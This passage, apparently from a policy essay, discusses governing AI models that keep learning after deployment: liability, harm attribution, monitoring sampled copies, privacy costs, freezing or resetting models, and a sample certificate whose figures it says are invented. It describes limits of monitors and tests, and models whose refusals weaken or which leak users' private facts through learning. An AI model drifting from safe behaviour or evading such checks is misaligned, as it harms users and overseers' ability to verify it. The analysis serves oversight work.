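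*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that government-authorised private bodies certify developers who volunteer. In return, the developers would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. The insurance agent didn't misuse anything, so this protection presumably wouldn't apply. If lawmakers extended it to ordinary use, developers would have less reason to limit what their models can learn from customers.

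A business that "modifies" a high-risk system could become its provider under the EU AI Act. It's unclear whether a business does so when its employees just use the system and the system learns. Schnurr asks for guidance on a similar case, in which employees gradually start using a general assistant for high-risk work without anyone deciding that they should. The Act doesn't appear to require a business that modifies a system to tell the original provider, who might first learn of the change from a lawsuit.

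A court would need to know whether learning after release contributed to the harm. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative warns that harm could come from the original training, the later learning or both. An investigator could first give the released weights the same request. If they produce the same harmful answer, the later learning probably wasn't necessary for the harm. If they don't, the investigator would have to work out which update changed the answer, and later updates depend on earlier ones. *Context Scaling* (2026) recommends records that link a harmful decision to the document, stored memory, tool output or model update that preceded it. Such records would narrow the search, but an update that came before the harm didn't necessarily cause it.

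### Monitoring copies and its privacy cost

Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues object that evaluators treat AI systems as fixed, and so overlook how a system's behaviour develops as it learns. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests continuous certification, in which regulators would see a model's behaviour in real time. A provider could partly achieve this by regularly testing a sample of copies, as described earlier.

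But tests detect only the differences they are designed to find. Qin and colleagues asked GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, which come from different companies, 24 questions about how an AI agent should behave, and both models gave the same answers to all of them. A regulator using this test wouldn't notice if a provider replaced one model with the other, so it might well miss a subtle change from learning. To find problems that nobody had thought to test for, the provider would have to examine real requests.

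That would expose many innocent users. Suppose one in a million requests to the example model is dangerous, and an automatic monitor catches them all but also flags one in a thousand harmless requests. Each day it would flag 10 dangerous requests and about 10,000 harmless ones, so human reviewers would read roughly 1,000 harmless requests for every dangerous one. Goemans and colleagues discuss keeping and inspecting records only when a very precise filter detects a particular kind of misuse, such as work on a pathogen. They doubt that monitoring on the necessary scale would be legally and commercially viable, even with technology to protect privacy.

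Copies that retain updates may also repeat what users told them, as a model did in Irregular's experiments. Sending fixed test questions to a copy is less intrusive than reading its user's conversations, but the answers could still contain private facts. The provider could run the tests itself and give the regulator only totals, such as how many of 315 copies failed. The regulator would then have to trust the provider or send its own inspectors. Monitoring a copy on someone's home computer would be even more intrusive.

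### Resetting or freezing above a risk level

Aviation regulators avoid most of these problems by approving only frozen models. A broader law could require models to be frozen, or reset after every request, wherever a mistake could cause serious harm, and let other models keep learning. The risk level would be easier to define by use, such as calculating drug doses, than by ability, because a learning model could cross an ability threshold after release. A provider could then offer hospitals a frozen version of a model that keeps learning elsewhere.

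*Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual* (2026) objects that frozen systems aren't safer, because as the world changes they either get worse or need people to step in, and both carry risks. This is a serious objection for a system like a bank's fraud detector, since criminals can change their methods faster than the bank can approve new versions. It is less convincing for a drug-dosing system, because human intervention lets someone test an update before it affects a patient, and the hospital can stop using the system in the meantime.

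The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative also suggests freezing only the parts of a model responsible for safe behaviour, but it isn't clear that anyone can separate those parts from the rest. A frozen part could still detect danger while the parts that keep learning stop responding to it, much like in the fine-tuned models that Cao and colleagues probed.

A reset requirement would have to cover stored notes as well as weights. Otherwise a provider could reset the weights and keep the same lessons as text, and Zhao and colleagues found that saving lessons as text can also weaken refusals.

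### A certificate for the example model

A certificate for the version with retained updates, the hardest to check, might contain the following lines. The test figures are invented.

| What the certificate would state | Can an outsider verify it today? |
|---|---|
| This company is responsible for the model and its update rule. | Yes |
| Every copy started from the checkpoint with this digest. | Yes for a downloaded file, but usually not for an online service |
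| Only this update rule has changed the weights. | Partly, by replaying a sample of updates from complete logs |
| In June, testers gave 100 dangerous requests to each of 315 randomly chosen copies, and the copies refused them all. | Yes, if the testers are independent and have access |
| Every user's copy refuses at least 97% of such requests. | No |
| Learning has changed answers only on subjects the user taught the copy. | No |
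| No copy has gained a dangerous ability since release. | No |
| The company can identify the update that caused any harmful answer. | No |
| The June results will still hold in July. | No |

Even the line about the starting checkpoint is hard to verify for an online service. *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served* reviewed public documents from 13 providers (seven model developers and six hosts). None published enough to trace a safety evaluation all the way to the system users get. Secure hardware or cryptographic proofs could help, but a provider would have to offer them.

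The June test can't support the line about every user's copy, because up to 5,000 copies could still be bad. The line about dangerous abilities is even harder to support, since testers would have to think of every such ability and check every copy for it. Supporting the July line requires knowing how quickly real copies change, which nobody has measured for a service like this.

Shared updates would make the line about refusals much easier to check. If updates were discarded, the July line would need only evidence that the weights reset, that the company hadn't changed the released checkpoint or the update rule, and that users were still sending similar requests. A regulator could therefore accept the verifiable lines for ordinary uses and require a reset where safety depends on the other lines.
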